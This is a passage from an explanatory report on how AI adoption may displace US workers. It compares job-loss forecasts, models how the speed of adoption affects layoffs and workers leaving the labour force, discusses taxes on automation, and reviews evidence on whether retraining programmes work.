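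Yet these occupations shrank mainly because more people quit or lost their jobs. The share of workers leaving each year rose in 19 of the 25, by 3.8 percentage points on average. Hiring rates fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. Since 2022, by contrast, hiring of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI has fallen, while departures haven't risen. Either AI is affecting jobs differently from earlier technologies, or most of its effect hasn't started yet.

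### Recessions as a trigger

A recession could make many firms reorganise at the same time. Changing how a team works risks disrupting profitable business, but when sales fall, firms have less business to disrupt and more need to save money. A company short of cash might also accept more AI errors, or do less checking, than it would in a good year.

Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu presented evidence for this pattern in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020). They studied routine occupations, such as clerical work and machine operation, whose tasks follow set procedures that computers or machines can take over. Almost all of the fall in US routine employment happened during downturns, and the jobs didn't come back. They argued that this explains why total employment recovered so slowly after recent recessions.

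Critics dispute the explanation more than the pattern. In *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle* (2015), Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan pointed out that many middle-skill workers are in industries that always shrink a lot in recessions, such as construction and manufacturing. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 countries outside the United States and found that industries with more routine work had not recently been slower to regain jobs. If technology alone caused the American pattern, other rich countries should have had it too.

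*Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn, 2018) provides better evidence that recessions speed up technological change. In the US cities that the 2008 recession hit hardest, employers raised the skills they asked for in job advertisements by more than elsewhere. The difference lasted until at least the end of 2015 and came with more investment in equipment, so employers weren't just being choosier while applicants were plentiful.

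Goldman applied the argument to AI in October 2026. Its economist Joseph Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs was stable in expansions and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In the 25 hard-hit occupations, each percentage-point rise in national unemployment went with an extra 4% fall in employment over five years. If unemployment rose by three points, an occupation that would otherwise have lost 25% of its jobs would lose about 37%. Some of those extra losses would probably have happened without new technology, because recessions destroy jobs of all kinds.

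Nobody has seen how employers use LLMs in a recession, since the last one ended before ChatGPT's release. Goldman doesn't predict a recession in 2027. It expects 2.4% growth and another year of low hiring and few layoffs, then a larger effect from AI in later years. The American history gives reason for concern about the next downturn, but it doesn't show that job losses will come only then.

### Comparing the forecasts

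Forecasts of AI job loss often count different things. McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many workers may have to move out of declining occupations. Goldman counts workers displaced from their current positions. A bookkeeper who loses a job to AI and finds another bookkeeping job would count as displaced in Goldman's estimate but not as changing occupation in McKinsey's.

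The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about AI's capability instead of jobs. Its panel included superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They estimated when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecast | What it counts | How much and by when | Basis |
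|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | Entry-level office jobs; unemployment | Half of those jobs gone and unemployment of 10–20%, within one to five years | Personal judgement |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Total employment at the firms surveyed | 0.7% lower within three years | Executives' expectations |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at all office work | 2050 (median expert) or 2047 (median superforecaster), if it happens this century | Panel survey |
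| Daron Acemoglu, 2026 | Job losses minus new jobs | Less than 2–4% within five years | Personal judgement |
| McKinsey, September 2026 | Workers who may need a new occupation | 6 to 16 million by 2035 | Scenarios for the pace of adoption |
| Goldman, October 2026 | Workers displaced, before counting new jobs | Up to 9% during the transition to AI | Effects of past technologies |

Goldman's method is the easiest to reproduce. In past data, each 1% that technology added to productivity was associated with up to 0.6% of workers losing or leaving their jobs and about 0.2% less hiring. Goldman expects AI to raise productivity by 15%, which would displace up to 9% of workers (15 × 0.6), while slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3% (15 × 0.2). Using the same 15%, the bank had estimated in August 2025 that 6% to 7% of workers would be displaced, within a range of 3% to 14%. The estimate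 therefore depends on how productivity gains from past technologies related to job losses, and on a productivity gain that hasn't happened yet.

The harm from 9% displacement also depends on how quickly it happens. The 9% amounts to about 15 million people, and Briggs expected the transition to take ten years. That is 125,000 people a month, compared with the 1.6 million whom US employers laid off in September 2026. If all 15 million were laid off over two years instead, monthly layoffs would rise by about 40%. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) used the earlier 6–7% to estimate that displacement over a decade would add 0.6 percentage points to unemployment, and warned that the effects would be much larger if it came early.

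Only a small part of these forecasts can be checked so far. Amodei's warning covers May 2026 to May 2030. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so the fastest version of his warning was wrong. For a slower version to come true, unemployment would have to rise by at least six points in three and a half years, slightly more than it rose around the 2008 financial crisis. His remark in May 2026 that people will do the remaining 10% of an automated job sounds less alarming, but he has not clearly withdrawn the warning. Tawil quotes him as saying he would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the losses.

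Goldman has also been too pessimistic in the short term. In March 2026 it expected unemployment to reach 4.5% that year, but the rate fell, partly because the labour force shrank. This doesn't refute Goldman's ten-year estimate, and it is too early to judge McKinsey's range or the executives' expectations.

Large job losses could come before the panel's distant dates, because they don't require AI to beat the best professionals at everything. An insurer can cut its claims department when AI is good enough at claims, even if AI still designs buildings poorly. Leicht, who expects AI to look like ordinary automation at first, guesses that much larger displacement would follow about five years later. If that is right, several years of mild effects wouldn't rule out large losses later.

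The moderate forecasts in the table fit events so far best. They depend on firms continuing to reorganise slowly and at different times, but a recession or a widely sold product could change that.

### Signs that the pace is changing

Firms' plans to use AI give some warning of a rise in actual use. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June actual use had matched that figure. Around the start of 2026, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI six months later, and the July readings were 21.5% and 21.8%. A sudden jump in planned use would therefore be worth taking seriously, although it would give only about half a year's notice and wouldn't show whether firms meant to cut jobs.

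Measures of reorganisation and employment are more informative about job loss.

| Measure | Recent reading | What would suggest acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of AI use | 57% of firms using AI have it in three or fewer functions | Most have it in many functions and use it to replace many tasks |
| Firms' reports of AI's effect on staff numbers | 2.0% report a decrease, 2.3% an increase | Decreases clearly outnumber increases |
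| Layoffs | 1% of employment a month | A rise concentrated in exposed occupations |
| Experienced workers in exposed occupations | Employment up about 10% since late 2022 | A fall like the one among workers aged 22 to 25 |
| Customer service employment | Projected to fall 5.3% in ten years | A fall of more than about an eighth in one year, faster than attrition allows |

Goldman recommends watching AI-related layoffs, because job losses from earlier technologies came mostly from people leaving. Current evidence on young workers makes hiring at least as important to watch. Weekly claims for unemployment benefits are the quickest official figure, and in early November their four-week average was 195,000, the lowest on record. Claims would reveal a wave of layoffs within weeks but miss most people who never got a first job.

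Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are a noisier measure. Cameron reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 121,401 announced job cuts that employers linked to AI in the first ten months of 2026, a fifth of all the cuts it recorded. Only 1,265 came in October. If layoffs in the official statistics had stayed at September's rate for all ten months, the AI-linked cuts would equal less than 1% of them. Companies also have their own reasons for naming or not naming AI.

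In a recession, most of these measures would get worse whether or not AI was responsible. Comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to AI within the same firms would help separate the two causes, and so would watching the recovery. If sales return and firms rehire drivers and warehouse staff but not bookkeepers, while each remaining bookkeeper handles far more work than before, AI will be a much more likely cause of the lost bookkeeping jobs than the recession alone.

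## Why does the speed of change matter as well as the total?

Employers can reduce staff without layoffs by not replacing people who leave, but only as fast as people leave. Suppose AI will eventually leave enough work for 60 people in an occupation of 100, and 10% of workers leave each year anyway. If employers stop hiring, 90 people remain after one year, 81 after two and about 66 after four. Employers who need to reach 60 within two years have to lay off 21 people. Those with four years lay off about 6, and those with eight years lay off nobody.

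| Time taken to reach 60 jobs | Layoffs | New people hired over eight years |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 0 | 80 |
| Eight years | 0 | 26 |
| Four years | about 6 | 24 |
| Two years | 21 | 36 |

The last column assumes that employers taking eight years cut five jobs a year, and that every employer replaces leavers once it is down to 60 jobs.

Even in the slow version, employers hire 26 new people over eight years instead of 80, so 54 people who would have entered the occupation never do. The two-year version is better for entrants, because employers go back to replacing leavers sooner and hire 36. Slowing the change therefore moves some of the loss from people who hold jobs to people who would have got them. Those would-be entrants usually lose less, because someone who hasn't yet trained as a claims handler can train for something else, while a handler aged 50 may have 25 years of experience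 that no other employer wants.

Losing entrants can also harm the occupation later. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models careers in which junior jobs lead to more productive senior ones. Automating junior work shifts more of a career's earnings to its later years. This makes the career less attractive, so fewer people start it and the supply of experienced workers falls. If the automation saves only a little money, the economy produces less. An occupation that shrinks gradually by not hiring beginners still has this problem.

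The example also assumes that people keep leaving at the same rate. If attrition fell to 5% a year, as it might when few employers are hiring, employers with four years to adjust would have to lay off about 21 people, as many as employers with two years and normal attrition.

### A queue for new occupations

Suppose 100,000 workers lose their jobs and need new occupations, and training courses and employers can together retrain and place 10,000 a year. If the losses are spread evenly over ten years, no backlog forms. If they are spread evenly over two years, only 20,000 workers have new occupations by the end of the second year and 80,000 are still waiting. The last of them waits another eight years, and the average further wait is four years.

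In the fast case, doubling the number of places from 10,000 to 20,000 a year cuts the average wait from four years to a year and a half.

Some people won't wait that long. If a tenth of those in the original queue gave up each year, about 25,000 of the 100,000 would never reach a new occupation. Economic forecasts can miss this if they leave out the transition. For example, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect economic growth, covers only two extremes, in which displaced workers either all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the labour force for good.

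### A model in which people give up

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, models the cases in between. In his model, AI eventually takes over the same share of jobs however fast firms adopt it. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, and the number of people displaced each year is:

final share × speed × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the fraction of the eventual automation that has already happened. Displacement peaks when a is one half, so the peak equals the final share times the speed, divided by four. Levy Yeyati sets the final share at 35% of jobs. At a speed of 0.15, displacement peaks after about 20 years at 1.3% of the workforce a year, while at a speed of 1.00 it peaks after about 3 years at almost 9%.

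Displaced workers look for work and retrain. Each year about 20% of those still trying find a job in an occupation that AI can't take over, and others give up and leave the labour force permanently. The share who give up each year is:

0.02 + 0.12 × congestion − 0.15 × wage

Congestion is the number of people newly displaced divided by the number retrained over the same period. The wage is what the remaining occupations pay, and it starts at 1. The exit rate can't fall below zero. If twice as many people lose their jobs as complete retraining, and the wage has fallen by 10%, the exit rate is 0.02 + 0.24 − 0.135, or 12.5% a year.

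Faster adoption raises the exit rate in two ways. More people lose their jobs than the system can retrain. Those who do retrain crowd into the same occupations and push down pay there, which gives the others less reason to keep trying.

| Outcome in the model | Slow (speed 0.15) | Fast (speed 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Year of peak displacement | about 20 | about 3 |
| Workers still in the labour force at the end | 93.2% | 85.3% |
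| Final wage in the remaining occupations, compared with the start | 80% | 85% |

Fast adoption leaves about 8% more of the original workforce permanently out of work. It also lowers wages for about the first 33 years. Wages end up higher because fewer people are left to compete for jobs, so a higher final wage doesn't mean that speed was good for workers.

These percentages are illustrations, because both speeds in the table fall outside the range of 0.3 to 0.6 that Levy Yeyati estimates for real adoption. He calculates that the best speed for society is 0.36, and compares it with a market speed of 0.90 that he also describes as illustrative. The model therefore doesn't establish that firms are now adopting AI too fast, but it gives a reason why they might be, since a firm that dismisses its clerks doesn't pay for the longer wait it causes clerks from other firms.

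Two of the model's assumptions matter more than the choice of speeds. The first is that people who leave the labour force never return, even after wages recover, so the permanent damage partly results from this assumption. The second is that a fixed percentage of the people waiting for retraining are placed, so placements double when the queue doubles. This is a looser limit than in the queue of 100,000. If the number of places were fixed, fast adoption would create a longer queue than the model predicts, though real training providers can add places when demand rises.

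In Levy Yeyati's model, society can bear faster change if retraining improves or new kinds of work are created more quickly. Firms also help when they retrain their own staff, because those workers never join the public queue. Levy Yeyati therefore doesn't conclude that governments should simply slow AI down. How well training programmes work in practice is a separate question.

### Older workers

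The age of the displaced workers changes the result. A companion paper, *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), assumes that older workers complete retraining at 60% of the rate of younger ones and are more likely to give up. Suppose that each year 20% of the younger workers waiting retrain and 5% give up, while 12% of the older workers retrain and 8% give up. One in five of the younger group would eventually leave the labour force, compared with two in five of the older group.

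In this model, fast adoption among an older workforce causes more people to leave work permanently than the sum of the separate effects of speed and age. The best speed of adoption is therefore lower where displaced workers are older.

Levy Yeyati shows that young people can make up most of the early job losses, because AI may take over junior tasks first, while older people make up most of those who never work again. This is consistent with the evidence that AI has so far mostly affected workers in their early twenties. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, similarly reports that Goldman Sachs economists think recent graduates may be the best equipped to recover from displacement by technology.

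### Why a faster change can help more people

*The Labor Market Consequences of Rapid Sectoral Shifts* (Grigsby and Zorzi, 2026) reaches a less gloomy result. It models workers of different ages and skills as demand for labour gradually falls in one sector and rises in another. In the model, more workers come out ahead when the change is faster, but the largest losses get larger, and lifetime earnings don't fall steadily as the change speeds up.

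A simplified example shows how this can happen. Two people each earn $50,000 a year in a declining industry. One is 40 and will work for another 25 years. The other is 57, will retire in 8 years and can't easily change occupation. After either 5 or 15 years, the old industry closes and jobs paying $60,000 open in a new one.

| Worker | Earnings if the change takes 15 years | Earnings if it takes 5 years | Effect of the faster change |
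|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40, moves to the new industry | $1,350,000 | $1,450,000 | +$100,000 |
| Aged 57, can find only a $25,000 job | $400,000 | $325,000 | −$75,000 |

The younger worker gains because they get the better job ten years earlier. The older worker loses because they would have retired before the slow change reached them. If the industry employs three such younger workers for every such older one, speeding up the change raises average earnings, but the older workers lose almost a fifth of what they would have earned.

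Grigsby and Zorzi apply their model to the shift away from fossil fuels and find that a transition ending in 2060 causes substantial earnings losses. Finishing it ten years earlier reduces the average loss but makes the worst losses a fifth larger.

Grigsby and Zorzi disagree with Levy Yeyati largely because they make different assumptions about the jobs people move into. In Levy Yeyati's main model, the number of tasks left for people is fixed, so arriving workers push down wages. In Grigsby and Zorzi's model, demand rises in one sector as it falls in the other, so faster change also brings good jobs sooner. Levy Yeyati's extended model gives a result closer to theirs, because the best speed of adoption is higher when new tasks appear faster.

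Fossil fuels may be a poor guide to AI. A country that closes coal plants has to build other sources of power, which need workers. An insurer that automates claims handling doesn't have to create other jobs, and new demand for workers may appear in a different industry years later. If that demand appears slowly, Levy Yeyati's model is the better guide. Both models imply that people who can't move lose more when the change is fast, so a rise in average earnings would be weak evidence that a fast transition was going well.

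### What happened to people who lost their jobs

Most displaced workers find another job, but many never get back to their old pay. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving employees in Pennsylvania who left firms that were making large cuts. In the long term, these workers earned on average about 25% less per year than they would have if they had kept their jobs. The losses were spread across industries and varied only slightly with age, which is some evidence that lasting damage is not mainly a problem for older workers. But later research found larger and longer-lasting losses among older workers, according to Levy Yeyati, who also cites findings that displaced workers over 55 are 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to find new work than those in mid-career.

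The losses are much larger when many other people are looking for work. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), by Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, studied men who lost stable jobs in mass layoffs. The men's lost earnings, added up over later years and discounted, equalled 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For someone who had earned $50,000 a year, that is a loss of $70,000 in the first case and $140,000 in the second.

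This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether speed matters, because it compares people who lost similar jobs when the labour market was more and less crowded. Recessions also reduce demand for everything, so the test isn't clean. But if many people in one occupation lost their jobs quickly, they could face similar crowding while national unemployment stayed low. A bookkeeper dismissed in the same month as thousands of other bookkeepers faces a bad market even if national unemployment is 4%. Bana points out that the national rate can hide large differences in workers' prospects.

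Imports from China are a larger example. They grew quickly in the 1990s and 2000s, and US regions that made similar goods lost manufacturing jobs. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed both the regions and the individual workers from 2000 to 2019 and found that people mostly didn't move to other industries or regions. Economists had expected them to, which would have spread the damage thinly.

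After 2010, the regions gained more jobs in health care, education, shops and restaurants than they had lost in manufacturing. But young adults and immigrants taking their first US jobs filled almost all of these positions. Former factory workers seldom moved into them and became less likely to leave the area. On average, these workers never fully made up their lost earnings. Autor and colleagues describe a new generation doing fairly low-paid work, much of it serving local families and older residents who no longer have jobs.

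Total employment can therefore recover while the people who lost their jobs don't. Officials who looked only at the number of jobs in these regions in 2019 would have concluded that the damage was over.

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) uses earlier research to estimate the losses. Between 1992 and 2007, the average worker in an industry exposed to Chinese imports lost income equal to half a year's pay at the 1990 level. Automation also caused large losses. By 2007, people who had held routine jobs in 1985 earned 16% less than similar workers in other occupations. These jobs declined over decades, so a slow change doesn't guarantee that people move to other work in time. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7% of workers in declining routine jobs left them each year. At that rate, about three-quarters would still be in those jobs after ten years.

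AT&T's telephone operators had a similar experience when the company replaced them with mechanical switches. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities that made the change at different times between 1920 and 1940. Automation eliminated most of the operators' jobs, but it didn't reduce the overall employment of young women who came of working age later, because clerical and service jobs grew. But women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working ten years later.

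Operators lost jobs to a new machine and factory workers lost them to foreign competition, but in both cases new generations found other work more easily than the people who lost their jobs. Neither case shows how much better those people would have done if the change had been slower, because each change happened at only one speed.

### Waiting for a new generation

How easily experienced workers can move into growing occupations depends on what those occupations require. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares how electricity and assembly lines changed US manufacturing after 1900 with how computers and communications technology changed US office work after 1980. For each period, it measures how employment and wages grew in the occupations that used the new technology most.

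Employment in those occupations rose strongly between 1900 and 1920, and older workers moved into them about as readily as younger ones. Wages in computer-intensive occupations rose quickly after 1980, but these occupations didn't start to gain employment relative to others until after 2000. Higher pay alone didn't bring older workers in, and younger workers accounted for all of the employment gain.

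Adão and colleagues trace this difference to skills. Older workers' tasks were fairly similar to those in the growing manufacturing occupations in 1900, but less similar to those in computer-intensive occupations in 1980. When the old and new tasks differ greatly, the economy adjusts only as new people enter the workforce. Guren, Hemous and Olsen find the same pattern in a model of trade, in which few existing workers change sector and most of the adjustment comes from new generations.

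New generations replace older workers slowly. If careers last 40 years, new entrants make up about 2.5% of the workforce each year. Suppose only entrants could move into a new kind of work. Shifting 10% of all workers into it would take 4 years if every entrant chose it, and 16 years if a quarter did. An AI transition that took 5 years would be over before most of the next generation had started work.

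The study covers only men, and it follows the occupations that technology helped, not the ones it destroyed. It also doesn't show whether AI will resemble manufacturing or computers. AI might narrow the skill gap by helping a former bookkeeper do technical work. But if the new jobs require an experienced professional's judgement, both displaced workers and beginners will struggle to get them.

A large change can be manageable when the new skill is easy to learn. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market* (2025), the economist Lawrence Summers gives the example of keyboards, which only a few people once used at work and almost everyone uses now. Far fewer people now have jobs that consist only of typing. Summers calls this a very big structural change that the economy managed.

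Slow adjustment also does harm, because everyone waits longer for the benefits of a new technology if people can't move into the work where it makes them most productive. In Adão and colleagues' model, making it much easier for existing workers to move cuts the welfare loss from the slow transition by a third. That improvement comes from workers moving faster, not from slower adoption of the technology.

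### The case for slowing adoption

If workers adjust slowly, one response is to slow the technology's arrival. But firms would then keep paying for work that AI could do more cheaply, so customers would wait longer for lower prices and the economy would produce less in the meantime.

In the occupation that shrinks from 100 people to 60, 81 people remain after two years of attrition and employers want to dismiss 21. If employers instead wait for people to leave, they reach 60 in just under three more years and pay for a total of about 28 extra years of labour, or roughly 1.4 years' pay for each layoff they avoid. That happens to match the average loss that Davis and von Wachter found when unemployment was low. On these figures, waiting would cost employers about as much as it saved workers, even if the extra staff produced nothing useful.

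The balance is harder to predict in a recession. The loss from each layoff doubles to 2.8 years' pay, which strengthens the case for waiting. But people also leave their jobs more slowly, and if attrition fell to 5% a year, waiting would cost 3.7 years' pay for each layoff avoided.

This comparison gives a lost dollar the same weight whoever loses it. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that this is a mistake. A displaced worker may earn very little for two years and then earn more, but most workers in that position can't borrow against the later income to get through the bad years. Firms don't take this into account when deciding when to automate, so they cut workers' incomes when those workers need money most. In their model, slowing automation is therefore efficient, even for a government that doesn't care about equality.

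Their best policy is a temporary tax on automation that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over ten years, and falls to almost nothing by year 25. With the tax, reaching half of the eventual automation takes 22 years instead of 16.

| Group | Effect of the tax, as a change in lifetime consumption |
|---|---|
| Workers whose occupations firms automate | +0.80% |
| Other workers | −0.19% |
| People who start work later | −0.08% |
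| Society as a whole | +0.20% |

The overall gain is small and depends heavily on the details of the model. In an earlier version, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) estimated a gain of about 4%, twenty times as much. They also acknowledged there that the policy reduces the total value of what the economy produces. The policy's benefit comes from when people receive income and who receives it.

Governments could in principle protect workers with payments, without delaying automation. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the average affected worker would need about $20,000 to benefit as much as they would from the tax. That is well below what a worker loses in a typical mass layoff, because the tax removes only part of the harm. But the payments would cost vastly more than the United States has budgeted for Trade Adjustment Assistance, its programme for workers who lose jobs to imports.

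Lehr and Restrepo also recommend a temporary tax, but distinguish it from slowing the technology. Suppose a person costs $100 to do some work and a machine costs $98. A 5% tax stops the firm from switching, and the economy loses only $2. If another machine does the work for $60, the firm still switches, and the economy keeps the $40 saving. If the technology had developed more slowly, the $60 machine might not exist yet, and the economy would lose that $40.

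A tax therefore delays the least valuable automation. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that the best tax on automating routine jobs would have been between 7.5% and 10% from 1985 to 1995, falling gradually afterwards. It would have removed the overall loss to workers in those jobs. They found no benefit from slower technological progress, even without a tax, and in their model faster progress is always better once the best tax is in place.

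This is an argument against pausing AI development to protect jobs, but not against pausing it for other reasons. It also suggests that governments should worry most about automation that saves employers very little. Automating a call centre causes as many layoffs when it saves the company 2% as when it saves 40%, but society gains far less.

Both tax estimates are based on the automation of routine jobs since the 1980s, which took decades. A much faster change would give workers less time to adjust, which could justify a higher tax at the start, but neither estimate covers that case. AI would also be harder to tax than industrial robots, because the same subscription can help a claims handler or replace one. A tax on both uses would discourage firms from using AI to help workers as well as to replace them.

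## Can retraining keep up?

A temporary tax on automation would give workers more time to change occupation, but they would still have to make the change. Governments usually try to help by paying for retraining. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* describes skills as the strongest defence against technological disruption, but Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Miami Herald, says retraining policy "has been one of the worst-performing categories of labor market intervention".

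### From the old job to the new wage

The course is only one part of retraining. Suppose an insurer dismisses a claims handler, who then needs a new occupation.

| Step | How long it takes | What fast change does |
|---|---|---|
| Realising that the old job won't come back | Often months | May help, because a sudden collapse is more obvious than a slow decline |
| Choosing a new occupation | Weeks or months | Makes advice about safe jobs go out of date |
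| Training | A month or two for a lorry driver, about a year for a practical nurse, two years or more for a registered nurse | Fills the courses |
| Getting hired | Often months | Brings more newly trained applicants for each job |
| Regaining the old pay | Years, if it happens | Holds down pay in the occupations that everyone is entering |

The handler will probably apply for other claims jobs first, which makes sense if insurers are only having a bad year. But most US states pay unemployment benefits for at most 26 weeks, so a handler who spends three months on failed applications has used up half of them before starting a course.

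Choosing a course is also hard. Most federal money for retraining comes through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which gives some job seekers training vouchers. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, cite research finding that voucher holders must choose from more than 75,000 programmes without comparable data on each one's results.

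*AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that about 70% of participants in WIOA's core programmes had jobs in the second and fourth quarters after leaving. That figure has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many would have found work without the programmes.

If the handler spends three months on applications, one month choosing, two years qualifying as a nurse and three months finding a post, more than two and a half years pass before the first wage. Many people can't afford that, even if the course is free.

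### Two large studies with different verdicts

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025). The revised version covers 1.9 million periods of WIOA training between 2012 and 2024. It matches trainees with similar workers who had asked for help but received only job-search assistance.

Studies of retraining need to compare trainees with similar untrained workers because people often enrol after an unusually bad spell, and their pay would have partly recovered without training. Economists call the fall in pay before training the Ashenfelter dip. Suppose a worker's pay falls from $10,000 a quarter to $6,000 before training and rises to $9,000 afterwards. If a similar worker's pay rises from $6,000 to $8,000 without training, then training added only $1,000 of the trainee's $3,000 gain.

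Hyman and colleagues estimate that the return to training for workers from occupations highly exposed to AI rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to about $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. They attribute the gains mainly to workers moving into less exposed occupations, and partly to courses that teach skills useful alongside AI. A gain of $3,000 a quarter is very large for people who had typically earned around $40,000 a year.

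The August 2025 version of the study was more cautious. Its data ended in 2023, and it gave one average return for the whole period, $1,470 a quarter, about 25% less than the return for workers from less exposed jobs. Hyman and colleagues also found that people who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who pursued more general skills. Most of the gains came from the latest years, when employers were short of staff. The researchers suggested that a training certificate counts for more when employers have to consider applicants they would normally reject.

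Both explanations could be right, since a haulage firm desperate for drivers will hire a former cashier with a new licence. But if the returns depend on a shortage of workers, they could shrink when AI displaces many people at once. Past evidence on this is mixed. The August version cites a review of more than 200 evaluations, which suggests that such programmes work better in weak labour markets.

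Jacobs and Canedy reach a much gloomier conclusion using over 23 million WIOA participation records from 2017 to 2023. Only 4.5% involved formal training, and most participants received lighter help such as job matching and careers advice. Among those with adequate records, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry.

Jacobs and Canedy score each person's outcome between −1 and 1. Half the score depends on the change in pay and half on whether the new work is less routine and so, by their measure, harder for computers to automate. The median score was 0.01, almost no change. About three-quarters of trainees earned more afterwards, but only 39% moved to jobs with less routine mental work, and 29% to jobs with less routine physical work. Trainees had previously earned about half as much as other participants, so some of their gain was probably recovery from a temporary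 drop in earnings.

The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. Hyman and colleagues examine whether training helps the people who receive it more than job-search assistance would, while Jacobs and Canedy examine whether the whole system moves people into work that is harder to automate. A system that trains fewer than one participant in twenty could help its trainees a lot without moving most participants into such work.

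They also measure safety differently. Lorry driving is the most common job after training, taken by 16% of trainees. A customer service representative who becomes a lorry driver moves away from work that an LLM can do, but the new job might be just as routine physically.

The measured benefit of training also depends on whom trainees are compared with. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, the share of participants whose score improved fell from 65% in the 2020 programme year to 48% in 2023, close to when Hyman and colleagues found the highest returns. Both findings could hold if trainees' pay stayed the same while similar workers without training lost $3,000 a quarter. Jacobs and Canedy would then record no gain in pay, even though training had left trainees $3,000 a quarter better off than they would otherwise have been.

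Jacobs and Canedy also matched trainees with similar participants and found that training lowered the score by a tiny 0.009. This conflict is harder to explain, because pay makes up half the score and a large gain in earnings should have raised it. However, they warn that their trainees and comparison workers still differed after matching. Only about 1% of their records had complete occupation codes.

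The August 2025 analysis by Hyman and colleagues has a similar weakness. It used about 108,000 of the 1.67 million training periods, mainly because so many records lacked occupation codes. People who never found a job after training are largely missing from both studies. Workers who choose training may also be more determined than those who don't, and matching on age, education and past pay can't remove that difference.

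Hyman and colleagues provide the better evidence that training can help people who take it, although $3,000 a quarter may overstate the gain. In Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?*, co-author Karen Ni warns against applying the results to everyone, because most of the trainees were lower-paid displaced workers. The study doesn't show what a dismissed lawyer or software engineer would gain.

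### What happens when chance decides who gets help

Assigning training places by lottery helps separate the effect of training from the effect of applicants' determination. The government ran such a lottery between 1987 and 1992 under an earlier law, the Job Training Partnership Act. Alberto Abadie, Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens reanalysed the results in *Instrumental Variables Estimates of the Effect of Subsidized Training on the Quantiles of Trainee Earnings* (2002). Over 30 months, training raised women's earnings by about $1,800, or 15%, and men's by about $1,600, or 9%, though the result for men could be due to chance. Only about 60% of the people who won a place used it.

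Jacobs says the same trial found no significant improvement, which seems too harsh given the result for women. Still, $1,800 over 30 months is $180 a quarter, a small fraction of the recent $3,000 estimate even after adjusting for inflation.

A later trial tested services under the Workforce Investment Act, the law that WIOA replaced. Jacobs reports that one-to-one counselling raised employment and earnings, but access to funded training had no positive effect within 30 months. Some people in the comparison group may have found training elsewhere, which would make the funded training look less effective than it was. The trial suggests that counselling works, and it would also be easier to expand than courses that need classrooms and equipment.

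Trade Adjustment Assistance offered people displaced by imports more generous help, with training and longer unemployment benefits. In a study Jacobs cites, participants worked much less than similar displaced workers in the first two years, when many were studying, and still earned slightly less after four years. Meyers and Besanko, in *Adjusting to Automation*, report that only 37% of the programme's trainees found work in the occupation they had trained for.

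Benjamin Hyman found a better result in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), which followed workers for longer. Some officials who decided which groups qualified were more lenient than others, so luck partly determined which of several similar groups were accepted. Over ten years, workers in the accepted groups earned about $50,000 more in total. Their yearly earnings were no longer higher by the end, but a four-year study would have missed much of the total gain.

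The best results come from sector-based programmes, which train people for particular jobs that local employers want to fill. Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of these programmes in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found that earnings rose by 12% to 34%. The programmes help with problems such as transport and childcare. They also screen applicants, so the results apply to people they judged likely to succeed.

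They can also be expensive. Year Up gives young adults about six months of classes followed by a six-month internship. A federally funded trial found that the programme cost about $28,000 per person and raised earnings by about $1,900 a quarter soon after it ended. About a quarter of participants didn't finish. If the gain lasted, it would exceed the cost in under four years, but a government would have to pay most of that cost before it saw any benefit.

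Apprenticeships also look promising. Jacobs and Canedy found that scores improved for 71% of apprentices, compared with 58% of participants without training, and some advantage remained after matching. But apprentices were younger than other participants and more likely to have a job when they started. They also made up only about 2% of WIOA trainees. Apprenticeships require employers who want more workers, so governments can't easily expand them when companies are cutting staff.

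### How many people could the system train?

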